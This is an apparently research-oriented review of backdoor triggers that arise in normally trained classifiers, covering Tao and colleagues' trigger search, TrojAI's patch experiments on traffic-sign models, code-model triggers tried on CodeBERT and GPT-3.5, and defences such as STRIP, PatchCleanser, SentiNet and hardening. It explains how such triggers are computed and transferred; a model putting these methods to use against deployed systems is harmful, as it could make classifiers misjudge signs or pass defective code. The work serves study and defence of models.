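In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, the image classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana", with 97% confidence. When they put a sticker printed with a computed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. In tests on edited images, pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked far less well than pasting in the patch. A training image may show several objects but has only one correct label. Brown and colleagues suggest that the network therefore learns to pick out the most conspicuous object, and that the patch is more conspicuous to it than any real object.

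Once someone has computed such a patch, others can download it, print it and use it without knowing anything about the model, so it offers much of the convenience of a planted trigger.

### A definition without an attacker in it

Brown and colleagues had found one kind of trigger. By the time of Tao and colleagues' study, researchers had planted many others, including colour filters, faint stripes and slight distortions of the image. To look for all of these in clean models, Tao and colleagues needed a definition that did not mention planting. It has four conditions:

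- Functionality: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, so that E[L(f(x), y)] ≤ η, where L is the loss.
- Exploitability: adding the trigger makes the model f give the target label.
- Uniformity: the same trigger function g does this for most inputs, not just for one. Together with exploitability, this gives E[L(f(g(x)), y_t)] ≤ τ.
- Stable human perception: a person would classify the input the same way with and without the trigger, so that E[L(f_h(g(x)), f_h(x))] ≤ γ, where f_h stands for the person's judgement.

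The limits η, τ and γ are small numbers. The formula with τ averages over every class if the trigger is universal, or over one victim class if the attacker only wants the model to misclassify, say, cats as birds.

The first three conditions amount to the high clean accuracy and high attack success rate of a planted backdoor. The condition on human perception is new. Without it, a function that replaced every picture with a photograph of a speed-limit sign would count as a trigger, and every accurate classifier would have a backdoor. The trigger can be visible, since people who see a yellow square on a stop sign still recognize the sign.

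None of the conditions depends on who made the trigger, or on whether anyone did. Tao and colleagues defend this by comparing triggers to security holes in ordinary software, which an intruder can use whether the programmer left them deliberately or by mistake. The definition is sensible for a defender who wants to know what an attacker could do to a model, but it doesn't help a buyer judge whether a supplier is honest, because it doesn't distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones.

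Nobody can compute f_h, so Tao and colleagues replaced human judgement with a distance. A small distance is supposed to mean that a person would still see the same thing. A function h turns each image into a set of measurements, Φ gives the distance between two such sets, and the requirement becomes Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β. For a patch, Φ counts the changed pixels. A colour filter changes every pixel, so there h measures the image's style instead.

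### The search

Tao and colleagues used two templates for the trigger function. The template for triggers that alter pixels directly is

g(x) = (1 − m(x))·x + m(x)·δ(x).

This is the equation from Neural Cleanse, except that the mask m and the pattern δ can depend on the image x. The trigger is a fixed patch if m and δ are constants, but if small networks compute them from x, its position and colours can change between images while still following a fixed rule.

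For changes of style, the template is

g(x) = Decoder(conv(Encoder(x))).

The encoder turns the image into more abstract features, such as colour and texture, and the decoder turns features back into an image. A single convolutional layer between them changes the features slightly. The encoder and decoder are ready-made, and the search adjusts only the convolutional layer.

With either template, the search minimises

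L(f(g(x)), y_t) + λ·k·[Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) / β]^b

on average over a set of clean images, where λ and k are fixed weights and b is greater than 1. The first term falls as the model gives the target label more reliably. The second penalises size, but hardly counts until the trigger comes close to the limit β. Suppose b is 10, an invented value. A trigger at half the limit then incurs about a thousandth of the penalty for one exactly at the limit, and a trigger 20% over the limit incurs about six times that penalty. Unlike Neural Cleanse, the search does not need the smallest possible mask, because Tao and colleagues only wanted to know whether the model had a usable trigger within the limit.

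The researchers picked 20 ImageNet classifiers at random from the official website of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers from two popular collections on GitHub. These 40 covered 34 architectures. The other 14 models were text classifiers from another public collection. An earlier version of the study, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), lists 56 models because it includes two that analyse compiled programs.

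Most searches used 300 images for an ImageNet model and 100 for a CIFAR-10 model. Searches for triggers that vary with the image needed 2,000 and 5,000, respectively. Tao and colleagues tried five or six random target labels per model for universal triggers, and three to five random pairs of labels for triggers aimed at one class. They counted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger it imitated.

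### 315 triggers

The search found 315 triggers. One of them, a patch covering 0.9% of the image, made the VGG16 model from the PyTorch website give the target label on 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In a 224 × 224 image, the patch changed about 450 pixels, the area of a square 21 or 22 pixels wide. Tao and colleagues compare it with a planted patch from an earlier study that covered 4.6% of the image, which is about 2,300 pixels, or a square 48 pixels wide.

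They conclude that the unplanted trigger is easier to exploit than the planted one. The sizes alone are weak support for this, since whoever plants a trigger decides how large it is. Gu and colleagues planted a single-pixel trigger, although on much simpler images. A fairer test would look for patches in clean and backdoored versions of the same model. TrojAI's researchers later did this with traffic-sign classifiers, and their results were weaker.

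The table gives success rates for universal triggers on the 20 CIFAR-10 models, grouped by the planted attack that each trigger imitates. Random guessing among the ten classes would produce the target label 10% of the time.

| Planted attack imitated | What the trigger does | Average success | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Replaces a small fixed area | 88.3% | 75.9%, 95.5% |
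| Dynamic | Adds a patch whose place and pattern depend on the image | 83.6% | 59.1%, 98.0% |
| Input-aware | Changes a few pixels, different ones in each image | 57.7% | 37.5%, 82.1% |
| Composite | Replaces half of the image | 99.95% | 99.86%, 100% |
| WaNet | Warps the image slightly | 31.5% | 18.9%, 46.4% |
| Invisible | Adds faint noise that depends on the image | 95.5% | 73.5%, 99.6% |
| Blend | Mixes a faint pattern into the whole image | 86.4% | 61.3%, 99.9% |
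| Reflection | Adds something like a reflection in glass | 79.7% | 60.5%, 91.9% |
| SIG | Adds faint stripes | 68.7% | 39.3%, 86.3% |
| Filter | Applies a photo filter | 68.0% | 29.5%, 94.4% |
| DFST | Gives the image the look of a sunrise | 89.8% | 74.1%, 98.1% |

WaNet is the clear exception. Its planted version twists the lines of an image in small, very specific ways. Tao and colleagues conclude that clean models have no counterpart, because such twists do not occur in ordinary photographs. An attacker who wants such a trigger has to plant it. Planting would probably also make several of the other triggers more reliable, since an average of 58% or 68% is well below what planted triggers usually achieve.

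The composite figure is the highest in the table and the least convincing. If half of a car photograph now shows an airplane, labelling it "airplane" is hardly a mistake. Tao and colleagues find the result unsurprising, and the trigger they show looks like part of an airplane. It passes their test because the planted composite trigger, which set the limit, also takes up half the image. A person might well hesitate over such an image, so the distance is a poor substitute for human judgement here.

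The figures are also the highest the search achieved for each model. An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit", may do worse than one who can accept whichever label is easiest to reach. On the ImageNet models, almost all the universal patches worked more than 80% of the time, but patches meant to make a model mistake one chosen class for another were generally less successful. There were exceptions. For example, a trigger whose position and pattern depended on the image made a clean DenseNet-161 model classify every cat as a bird, and it was no larger than the corresponding planted trigger.

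For the text classifiers, Tao and colleagues searched only for words to insert. In their best-known example, adding the word "tomatoes" to positive film reviews made a classifier label them negative. The reported success rate was 90% on test reviews from both IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. Every one of the 14 models had a trigger of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time. For classifiers of news articles, triggers of two to six words worked more than 90% of the time.

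One of the text triggers raises the same doubt as the composite images. Adding "compelling refreshing refreshing" to the start of a hostile review made a model classify it as positive. These are words of praise, and giving them too much weight is a cruder error than reacting to "tomatoes". A person would still see that the review is hostile, but would understand the mistake.

Tao and colleagues also looked for a kind of trigger that nobody had planted before. They split each image into frequencies, which separate broad shapes from fine detail, and limited how far the search could change them. In the 20 CIFAR-10 models, they found triggers that worked 89.4% of the time on average. These mostly changed the fine detail and looked like raindrops or ripples. A defender who only checks for known kinds of planted trigger would miss some of a clean model's weaknesses.

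### Whether these attacks are harder to detect

One certain advantage of attacking a clean model is that there is no tampering to find. Tao and colleagues tested several kinds of defence against planted backdoors and argue that such defences largely fail to stop unplanted triggers.

STRIP filters inputs while the model is in use. It blends each image with many clean ones and measures how much the model's answers vary. A planted trigger tends to dominate every blend, so the answers hardly vary and STRIP rejects the image. Tao and colleagues set it to reject 1% of clean images and tested it on 20 ImageNet models, with 1,000 clean images and 1,000 triggered ones. For universal patches, it let through fewer than 20% of the triggered images on only four models. For patches aimed at one class, it did so on one model, and for style changes on none. This may be because unplanted triggers consist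 of features the model also uses on ordinary images, so blending in other pictures obscures them. Activation Clustering, which looks for a separate group of inputs in the model's last hidden layer, also failed to detect them.

Three existing scanners found only some of the 315 triggers in the models. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and Pixel found 65, all of them patches. Finding 24 is poor coverage for a defender who wants a list of a model's weaknesses. But for a buyer who wants to know whether someone tampered with the model, the ideal number would be zero, because nobody had tampered with these models and any trigger found might set off a false alarm.

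The same ambiguity affects another test. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter developed a way to recover triggers from backdoored models. When Tao and colleagues ran it on a clean ImageNet model, the patterns it produced worked only about 2% of the time. They count this as a failure because the method missed the model's unplanted triggers, but a test for tampering should find nothing in a clean model.

Certification is a stronger defence because it comes with a proof. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) assumes that the attacker controls everything inside one square of limited size, anywhere in the image. The program masks part of the image, runs the classifier, and repeats this with the mask in other positions, chosen so that at least one of them hides the whole square. If all the labels agree, the program returns that label. If not, it takes each masked copy whose label differed from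 the majority and adds a second mask in every position. If the first mask already hides the square, the second should not change the label, so the program returns a label that stays the same under every second mask. If there is no such label, it returns the majority label.

For some images, Xiang and colleagues can prove that no patch of the assumed size will make the program give a wrong answer. They proved this for 62.1% of ImageNet test images, assuming a square patch covering 2% of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes the method as the state of the art for classifiers that give one label per image.

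PatchCleanser could certify only 0.20% of images with Tao and colleagues' patch triggers, and none with their three other types of trigger. Tao and colleagues explain that many of these triggers spread over a large area, and that a mask big enough to cover them would hide the object too. A planted trigger with the same spread would defeat the masks in the same way, because the limit is on the trigger's size and shape. The proof holds for any content of the square, whoever chose it. At ImageNet resolution a 2% square is about 32 pixels wide, so the VGG16 patch should fit inside it if its pixels lie close together. The 0.20% is hard to reconcile with 62.1% unless the patches in this test were larger or more scattered than the masks allowed for.

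These tests used only triggers found in clean models. For planted triggers, Tao and colleagues relied on earlier papers, which tested different triggers on different models. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of tampering with the model from the effect of the trigger's form.

*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared planted and unplanted triggers in models that read program code. Renaming a variable to "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" was enough to make one model, CodeBERT, classify a piece of defective code as sound. On three models that check code for defects, including CodeBERT, planted triggers worked almost every time. Unplanted triggers worked an average of 68% of the time on one model, 38% on CodeBERT and 6% on the third.

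The unplanted triggers were less effective than planted ones, but they also changed the model's internal activity less. Chen and colleagues measured how far each kind shifted CodeBERT's internal representation of a piece of code. In the last layer, the average distance was 7.8 for planted triggers and 2.8 for unplanted ones. Inputs with a planted trigger formed a separate cluster in the deeper layers, while those with an unplanted trigger stayed mixed in with ordinary code. This supports Tao and colleagues on defences based on internal activity. Part of the difference may come from the unplanted triggers' weaker effect, since a trigger that often fails to change the model's answer can be expected to change its internal activity less.

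Other filters do not depend on how the trigger came about. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses the fact that a universal patch has to work on many images. Its program finds the region of an incoming image that most influenced the model's answer, cuts it out and pastes it onto a set of clean images. If most of those now get the same label, the region is suspicious. A large object could also do this by covering up what is underneath, so the program repeats the test with the region filled with noise, which stops a real trigger from working.

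Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on backdoored networks and on clean ones attacked with patches like the toaster sticker. On average, it caught 96.22% of the malicious images and let through 95.36% of the clean ones. When they attacked SentiNet with full knowledge of how it worked, they could evade it only by making a patch so inconspicuous to the model that it no longer worked on most images. Tao and colleagues cite SentiNet but did not test it. It looks for a small region, so it would probably miss colour filters and other triggers that cover the entire image. For patches, though, these results are good evidence that attacks on clean models can be detected.

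### The defender can run the same search

Defences that remove planted backdoors had little effect on unplanted triggers. Fine-pruning, for example, disables neurons that are inactive on clean images and then briefly retrains the model. This can remove neurons that only detect a planted trigger, but unplanted triggers use features the model learned from its normal training data. In the CIFAR-10 models, patches worked as well after pruning as before, and style changes worked nearly as well as before.

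Hardening was more successful. It uses the attacker's method of searching for triggers, but does so during training and teaches the model to give the correct label despite them. Tao and colleagues hardened one CIFAR-10 model once with patches and once with style changes. The table gives the success rate of each type of trigger afterwards.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Patch | Dynamic | Input-aware | Composite | Filter | DFST |
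|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 95.0% | 75.4% | 21.0% | 100% | 47.6% | 89.9% |
| Hardened with patches | 91.0% | 26.9% | 11.5% | 9.6% | 100% | 35.9% | 73.3% |
| Hardened with style changes | 92.0% | 82.1% | 52.9% | 13.0% | 100% | 0% | 35.8% |

Training against patches also helped against two related types of trigger, but helped much less against changes of style. Neither version had any effect on composite triggers, which is perhaps to be expected, since half of each image really does show something else. Accuracy fell by about two points at most, a modest loss, but only one model was tested.

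Ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly up to some size, reduced accuracy more. Tao and colleagues tested five ImageNet models with increasing amounts of it. At the lower levels, patches still worked more than 70% of the time. At the highest level, the search needed a patch larger than the permitted size, but that model's accuracy was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for a normally trained one. Style changes had uneven results, working 20% of the time on a mildly trained model and 60% on a more strongly trained one.

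The success of hardening points to a weakness in the claim that attacks on clean models are harder to detect. Someone who plants a backdoor already knows the trigger, while the defender has to find it. An attacker who starts from a clean model has to search for a trigger, and the model's owner can run the same search first, with the same weights and usually far more data.

An owner can learn that a model is vulnerable without finding every trigger an attacker might use, because a model can have very many. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained a different universal perturbation each time they shuffled their sample images. After they retrained one network on images carrying perturbations from a set of ten, a newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7% before retraining.

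Chen and colleagues had more success defending code models. Four of the five defences they tried gave inconsistent results. The fifth searched for triggers and retrained the model to ignore them, which cut the triggers' success rate from 68% to 1% on the most vulnerable defect detector and from 38% to 2% on CodeBERT, with no loss of accuracy. But they tested the retrained models with triggers from their original search, so a new search might find others that work.

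### What the attacker gives up

Tao and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's weights and a few sample inputs. That is realistic for a model posted on a public website, but if a company keeps its model on its own servers, the attacker has to find a trigger using a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Tao and colleagues found that it often did when the two models had the same training data. Brown and colleagues computed patches on four classifiers and tested them on a fifth. These patches had to be larger than the ones for classifiers they had access to. A patch also had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only if it took up a significant part of the picture.

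The weights of the language model GPT-3.5 are not public, so Chen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate its summaries of program code, then searched the small model for triggers to try on GPT-3.5. They found three that worked on the small model. On GPT-3.5, one of the three worked 12% of the time and the other two failed.

An attacker may be able to attack a product without having access to it if the product uses a component similar to public ones. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, studied CLIP, a method for training image encoders on pictures with captions. Many systems that answer questions about images contain a CLIP encoder. Huang and colleagues built a universal perturbation using up to 64 public encoders. To save time, their program used only a few at each step, favouring those that the current perturbation fooled least but still sometimes choosing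 the others. The resulting perturbation worked on encoders not used in the search and on larger systems built around them, and it worked better when the program had more encoders to choose from. In a targeted version, the attacker writes a short description, and the search finds a perturbation that makes any image resemble that description to the encoder.

With or without access, the attacker can't freely choose the pattern. Brown and colleagues could make their sticker look like a tie-dyed peace sign and keep much of its effect, but they still had to let the search alter the details. Text allows even less freedom. "Tomatoes" happened to work on one film-review classifier, but the name of a particular film might not, even if an attacker wanted to use it. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose that name as the trigger, and every reviewer who mentions the film will then unknowingly set it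 off.

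## The same patch attack tried on clean and backdoored traffic-sign models

Tao and colleagues attacked only clean models, so their results don't show how well the same attack would work on backdoored ones. TrojAI's testers had many of both, and Reese and colleagues describe an experiment that ran the same patch attack on clean and backdoored models.

The testers wanted to know whether their scoring was sound. The contests marked a detector wrong whenever it reported a backdoor in a clean model. If some clean models had triggers that worked as well as planted ones, a detector could lose points for finding a trigger that worked.

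*EX-RAY* describes a clean model from the August 2020 round with two classes of sign that were both blue octagons and differed only in the small symbol at the centre. When the scanner ABS searched for a trigger that would turn the first class into the second, it found a patch resembling the second sign's symbol. The patch was about as small as a planted trigger, so ABS and Neural Cleanse both reported a backdoor. Accepting only tiny triggers would have missed the larger planted ones, because the polygons planted in that round covered from 85 to 3,200 pixels. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

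### Clean models that many detectors misjudged

Before attacking any models, a team at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that backdoor detectors tended to get wrong. In each round, it took every research team's best detector and checked which clean models the detector gave a more than 50% chance of having a backdoor. If at least half of these detectors misjudged a clean model, the laboratory called it a "natural vulnerability candidate". In nine of the first twelve rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were candidates. The other three rounds had one or two candidates each.

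August 2020 was one of those three rounds. It had 2 candidates among 72 clean test models, although misleading triggers were common in that round. A scanner with a filter such as Ex-Ray can find a misleading trigger and still judge the model correctly.

The laboratory compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random, equally sized groups of clean models. It flagged a setting if the candidates were more unusual than 95% of the random groups. In the image round of February 2021, it flagged only the strength of adversarial training. Most candidates had been trained against the largest changes to their images. In the sentiment round of March 2021, the candidates again had stronger adversarial training on average, but the laboratory flagged other settings too. Half of the 36 candidates had been trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 collections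 in use.

A test at the 95% level flags about one harmless setting in twenty, and the February round had only six candidates, so that result alone could be luck. A pattern that appeared in several rounds is less likely to be. But many clean models with equally strong adversarial training caused no trouble, and nobody checked whether the candidates had usable triggers. A separate analysis of backdoored models also linked adversarial training to how well detectors did, though in the February round the models with a middling number of training steps were the easiest to detect. The testers had used adversarial training partly to make planted triggers stand out, and at least for clean models it may have had the opposite effect.

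### Adversarial training can make planting easier

Adversarial training also affects how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu compared two networks of the same design trained on poisoned data, one in the ordinary way and one adversarially. They poisoned the data by adding a small patch to some images of the target class, leaving every label correct. Turner and colleagues had found that this attack rarely works unless the attacker first makes the images harder to classify.

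| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 98.8% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 79.3% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% | 55.5% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each network uses. An ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that predict the label well but can be destroyed by a tiny change. Adversarial training makes those patterns unreliable, so the network depends more on large, clear features. A trigger is a clear feature that always comes with the target label. This can't be the whole explanation, because a trigger that only removed the blue from a few pixels, which is hard for a person to see, also worked better after adversarial training, rising from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10.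 Another possible reason is that adversarial training makes every training image harder to classify, much as Turner and colleagues did to their poisoned images.

The effect matters most for weak attacks. When Weng and colleagues used mislabelled images instead, as in BadNets, a simple patch worked at least 98% of the time on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, so adversarial training could hardly have helped the attacker. Adversarial training did not stop such attacks either. In *Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine Learning Models*, Soremekun, Udeshi and colleagues (2020) mislabelled 1% of the training images and planted backdoors that worked 96% of the time on average in adversarially trained models.

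But adversarial training can also make a backdoor easier to find. Soremekun and colleagues took 500 random training images and altered each one until the model classified it with high confidence as a given class. With an adversarially trained model, the altered images usually look to a person like that class. For the target class of a backdoored model, some came to look like the class and others acquired a copy of the trigger. The two kinds formed separate clusters in the last hidden layer, and the researchers could detect these clusters without the poisoned images.

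The two teams disagree about Neural Cleanse. Soremekun and colleagues expected it to be useless on adversarially trained models, because such models resist the kind of fixed change it searches for. Weng and colleagues found that it worked better on these models than on ordinary ones. With a complex watermark as the trigger, repair with Neural Cleanse cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and from 92.7% to 1.2% on an adversarially trained one. This is reasonable evidence against the first team's expectation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary network was trained on mislabelled images and the adversarially trained one on correctly labelled images.

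### The patch experiment

TrojAI's researchers tried the patch attack on the test models from Round 11 (September 2022), of which 108 were clean and 108 had backdoors. The round's models had been trained on synthetic images based on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. The triggers were again polygons or colour filters, and the researchers concentrated on polygons because the teams had used trigger inversion mainly to find them.

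The researchers wanted patches that an attacker could plausibly use on a real sign. TrojAI's image generator put the polygon on the sign first and then added effects such as rain and fog, some of which block a gradient search. They adapted the process so that they could optimise a patch and still produce images almost identical to the training images. For each search, they randomly chose one class of sign and looked for a patch that made the model give all those signs the same wrong label.

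The patches went either in the background or on the sign, with three sizes for each position. Background patches sat in the top right corner and were 48, 32 or 16 pixels wide, in images 256 pixels wide. Patches on the sign covered 50–75%, 35–50% or 5–15% of its area, and the smallest matched the planted polygons in size. The researchers ran each attack five times per model from different random starting points, and recorded the median and best success rates.

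Large patches in the background worked consistently well on both clean and backdoored models, probably because the models treated the patch as the main sign. The smallest background patches usually had a median success rate below 20%, although some did much better. Small patches worked better on the sign than in the background. Averaged over all the attacks, the backdoored models were slightly harder to fool than the clean ones.

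The one clear exception was that some attacks using small or medium patches on the sign had very high success rates on backdoored models that clean models did not match. Among the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models, 73% produced the same wrong label as a planted trigger when the starting class already had one. When it had none, only 18% produced a label that any planted trigger in the model used. Most of the patches that reproduced a planted trigger's effect also looked like the trigger, but one patch on the sign had the same effect as a planted colour filter, which it could not have resembled.

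The search had evidently found the planted backdoors without any information about them. To compare the models' other weaknesses, the researchers removed every patch that shared its original or new label with a planted trigger. Success rates on clean and backdoored models were then similar for every size and position. The comparison is fair because they chose which patches to remove by label, not by success rate.

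To test whether any patch of the right size would work, they also replaced the optimised pattern with plain black, random noise or a sign the model had never learned. In the background, black and noise had no effect at any size, and the unfamiliar sign did much worse than an optimised patch. All three worked better on the traffic sign itself, presumably because they hid part of it, and black worked best. At the smallest size, noise and the unfamiliar sign had success rates below 10% in almost every case. The optimised patches did better than all three in every test, so most of their effect came from the pattern.

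### How much better the planted triggers were

Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, because they worked almost every time and the optimised patches did not. They put the limit for small patches on the sign at 80%, writing that no such patch "having the same source or target label as an intentional trigger" exceeded that figure. This contradicts the rest of their account, in which the patches with those labels had rediscovered planted triggers and many of them exceeded 80%.

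The sentence probably means patches that did not share a label with a planted trigger, but even this reading is hard to reconcile with the 18% figure. If that figure covers only patches that worked more than 80% of the time, most patches above the supposed limit had no connection with a planted trigger. The exact 80% limit is therefore unreliable. The broader finding is better supported, since the unusually high success rates occurred only in backdoored models, and the difference from clean models disappeared once the researchers removed the patches linked to planted triggers.

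Reese and colleagues also conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not seem to distort the contest scores. The original question was whether clean models that are easy to attack are also the ones that detectors misjudge. Round 11 is a poor test of this because only one of its 108 clean models had fooled at least half of the teams. The image round of December 2020 had 11 such models and would have been a better test.

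### Why the result is weaker than for the 54 models

The Round 11 patches are less encouraging than Tao and colleagues' triggers for an attacker who hopes to avoid planting a backdoor, but they were also tested under harder conditions. Tao and colleagues added their patches to finished images, so the model received exactly the pixels the search had chosen. In Round 11, the patch had to stay on the sign and still work after changes in weather and lighting.

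The models from the PyTorch website had ordinary training, whereas the Round 11 models had adversarial training of varying strength. The strongest adversarial training had also hindered Tao and colleagues' search. Tao and colleagues tried many kinds of trigger and reported the best result for each model. The Round 11 researchers tried only patches, on randomly chosen classes, and based much of their comparison on the median of five attempts.

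The Round 11 search had the easier task in one respect, because it could settle on any wrong label as long as it was consistent. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them matters most. The two results are still compatible, since clean models do have triggers, but those triggers are less reliable than planted ones under realistic conditions. An attacker who needs a sign misread nearly every time, in any weather, therefore has a good reason to plant a backdoor, while one who needs it misread only sometimes may not. Reese and colleagues themselves describe the success rates on clean models as concerning.

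### Other patterns that set off a planted backdoor

The rediscovered triggers also show that people other than the attacker can use a backdoor. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, had made this argument two years before Round 11. They made a backdoored classifier less sensitive to small changes by adding random noise to each image, cleaning the image with a second network and taking the most common answer over many repetitions. They then computed large adversarial changes against this steadier version. The resulting images often contained blotches in the trigger's colours. A person chose a blotch and used it, or just its colour, as a new patch.

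On a classifier of five kinds of photograph, the best new patch worked 89.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the attacker's own trigger. On samples of 20 models from each of four early TrojAI datasets, the new patches' average success ranged from 98.8% on the simplest dataset to 82.2% on the hardest. Sun and colleagues also taught the method to five people with basic knowledge of machine learning. The patches these people made worked 97% of the time on backdoored models from the simplest dataset and 6% on clean ones.

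That gap is much wider than the one in Round 11, probably because of how people made the patches. They copied something visible from an image without optimising it further, which works well if a backdoor has left a pattern to copy. The 6% is therefore weak evidence of how well a gradient search could do against the same clean models.

If many patterns set off the same backdoor, removing one of them may not be enough. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, explain this through the model's internal features. Let φ(x) be the list of feature values that the network passes to its last layer for an image x. Abad and colleagues averaged these values over clean images and over the same images with the planted trigger. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives the backdoor direction d. They then searched for a small change to an image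 that maximises

−ℓ(y_t, f(x)) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩.

The first term rises as the model becomes more confident in the target label. The second rises as the features move along d, and β sets its weight.

The paper gives a plausible geometric argument that alternative triggers must exist, but the argument depends on several assumptions and is not the proof promised in the abstract. In a backdoored model, the last layer adds a large amount to the target label's score when the features move along d. A network reduces many pixel values to far fewer features, so many image changes besides the planted trigger can produce the same movement. Abad and colleagues tested the claim about the last layer by moving the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images directly along d. The probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance to the triggered features, and was close to 100%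 at the full distance.

They then repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 models with two existing methods and repeated the search. BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate the internal activity of a clean model.

| Planted attack | Planted trigger after BAN | New search after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | New search after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
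| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Random guessing would give the target label 10% of the time, so the planted triggers had mostly stopped working. Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor itself remained. The table doesn't establish this, because their search computes a separate change for each image, as an ordinary adversarial attack does. A high success rate after a repair may mean only that the repaired model is as easy to fool as any other.

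Abad and colleagues tested their clean models only with the planted triggers, which had no effect. They didn't run the same search on models that never had a backdoor, which is the obvious control and one the Round 11 researchers ran with their patches. They compared their method with an ordinary search for the target label that ignored d. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary search worked 97% to 99% of the time for three of the four backdoors, with no pixel changing by more than 8 steps out of 255. When an attack only had to cause some wrong answer, the target label was among the least common results, so a defender can't identify a backdoor by checking which labels such attacks usually produce.

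They also retrained the backdoored models on the altered images with the correct labels. Afterward, a new search still worked 97% of the time on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor. Again, this may not be specific to backdoors, since similar retraining did not protect Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' clean network from new universal perturbations.

The face-recognition model that Wang and colleagues pruned is firmer evidence that a repair can miss a backdoor, because the attacker's trigger kept working after the recovered one had stopped. Both triggers were single patterns that worked across many images, and the attacker's worked only because someone had trained the model to respond to it. A defender who has disabled one trigger therefore has good reason to search for another, preferably one that works on many images, and to run the same search on a comparable clean model to see how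 much success is normal.

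## How ordinary training data produce triggers

Photographs of koalas often show eucalyptus leaves, because koalas live in eucalyptus trees. A classifier trained on such photographs can learn to recognise the leaves as well as the animal. The leaves are then a spurious feature, one that often appears with an object but is not part of it. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, 2023) looked for such features in ImageNet classifiers and collected web photographs that showed the feature without the object. Four classifiers labelled eucalyptus leaves "koala", bird feeders "hummingbird" and graffiti "freight car". Some of the photographs contained an object with its own ImageNet label, such as bees on a feeder, and still got the wrong label.

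These are selected examples, so they don't show how often adding eucalyptus to a picture would change its label. But they suggest that unplanted triggers might come from patterns that go with one label in the training data. A model can learn such a pattern the same way it learns an attacker's yellow square.

### Searching the dataset instead of the model

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed a model to compute their universal perturbations, and Tao and colleagues needed one to find their triggers. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) asked whether an attacker could build something similar from a dataset's statistics, without optimising it against any model. They began by searching ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels.

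Such a search finds many correlations that are due to chance. Suppose someone compares 1,000 patterns with each of 1,000 labels. A test that wrongly passes one unrelated pair in twenty would produce about 50,000 false links among the million pairs. Mandal and colleagues therefore used statistical controls to discard chance correlations before testing the remaining patterns on models.

The tests on models also need a comparison, because almost any damage to an image changes some answers, as the plain black patches did in TrojAI's experiment. A pattern taken from the "koala" photographs is a good candidate for a trigger only if it moves the model's answers towards "koala" more than other damage does. Mandal and colleagues report that their patterns changed predictions in the expected direction, had more targeted effects than generic corruptions, and carried over between architectures.

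This is good evidence that some weaknesses come from the data, since no model was used to make the patterns. It doesn't show that the patterns work as well as planted triggers. According to a summary on the document-sharing site DocShare, which may be machine-written, the target label rises into the top few of the model's ranking but doesn't consistently reach first place. If that is accurate, the attack success rate would often be low, because it counts only first place. The advantage for the attacker would be that making the pattern requires neither the model's weights nor a substitute model, as long as the victim trained on a dataset the attacker can also get.

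An attacker can search an existing dataset for objects to use as backdoor triggers. UChicago SAND Lab's *Natural Backdoor Datasets* treats each kind of object in a photo collection as a point and joins two points when the objects appear in the same picture. An object with many connections could serve as a trigger for all the classes it is joined to, because the collection already has pictures of them together. The attacker doesn't need to edit any images but still has to poison the training set with those pictures, so this is a planted backdoor.

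### Triggers that carry over between models

Tao and colleagues also tested the influence of the data by finding triggers on some models and trying them on others. In one experiment they trained three CIFAR-10 models, each on a random 80% of the training images, and searched each model for a patch that would make it classify images of one chosen class as another. All three patches were mostly blue. The table shows how often each patch worked.

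| Patch found on | Tried on model 0 | Tried on model 1 | Tried on model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Model 1 | 85.9% | 91.8% | 91.5% |
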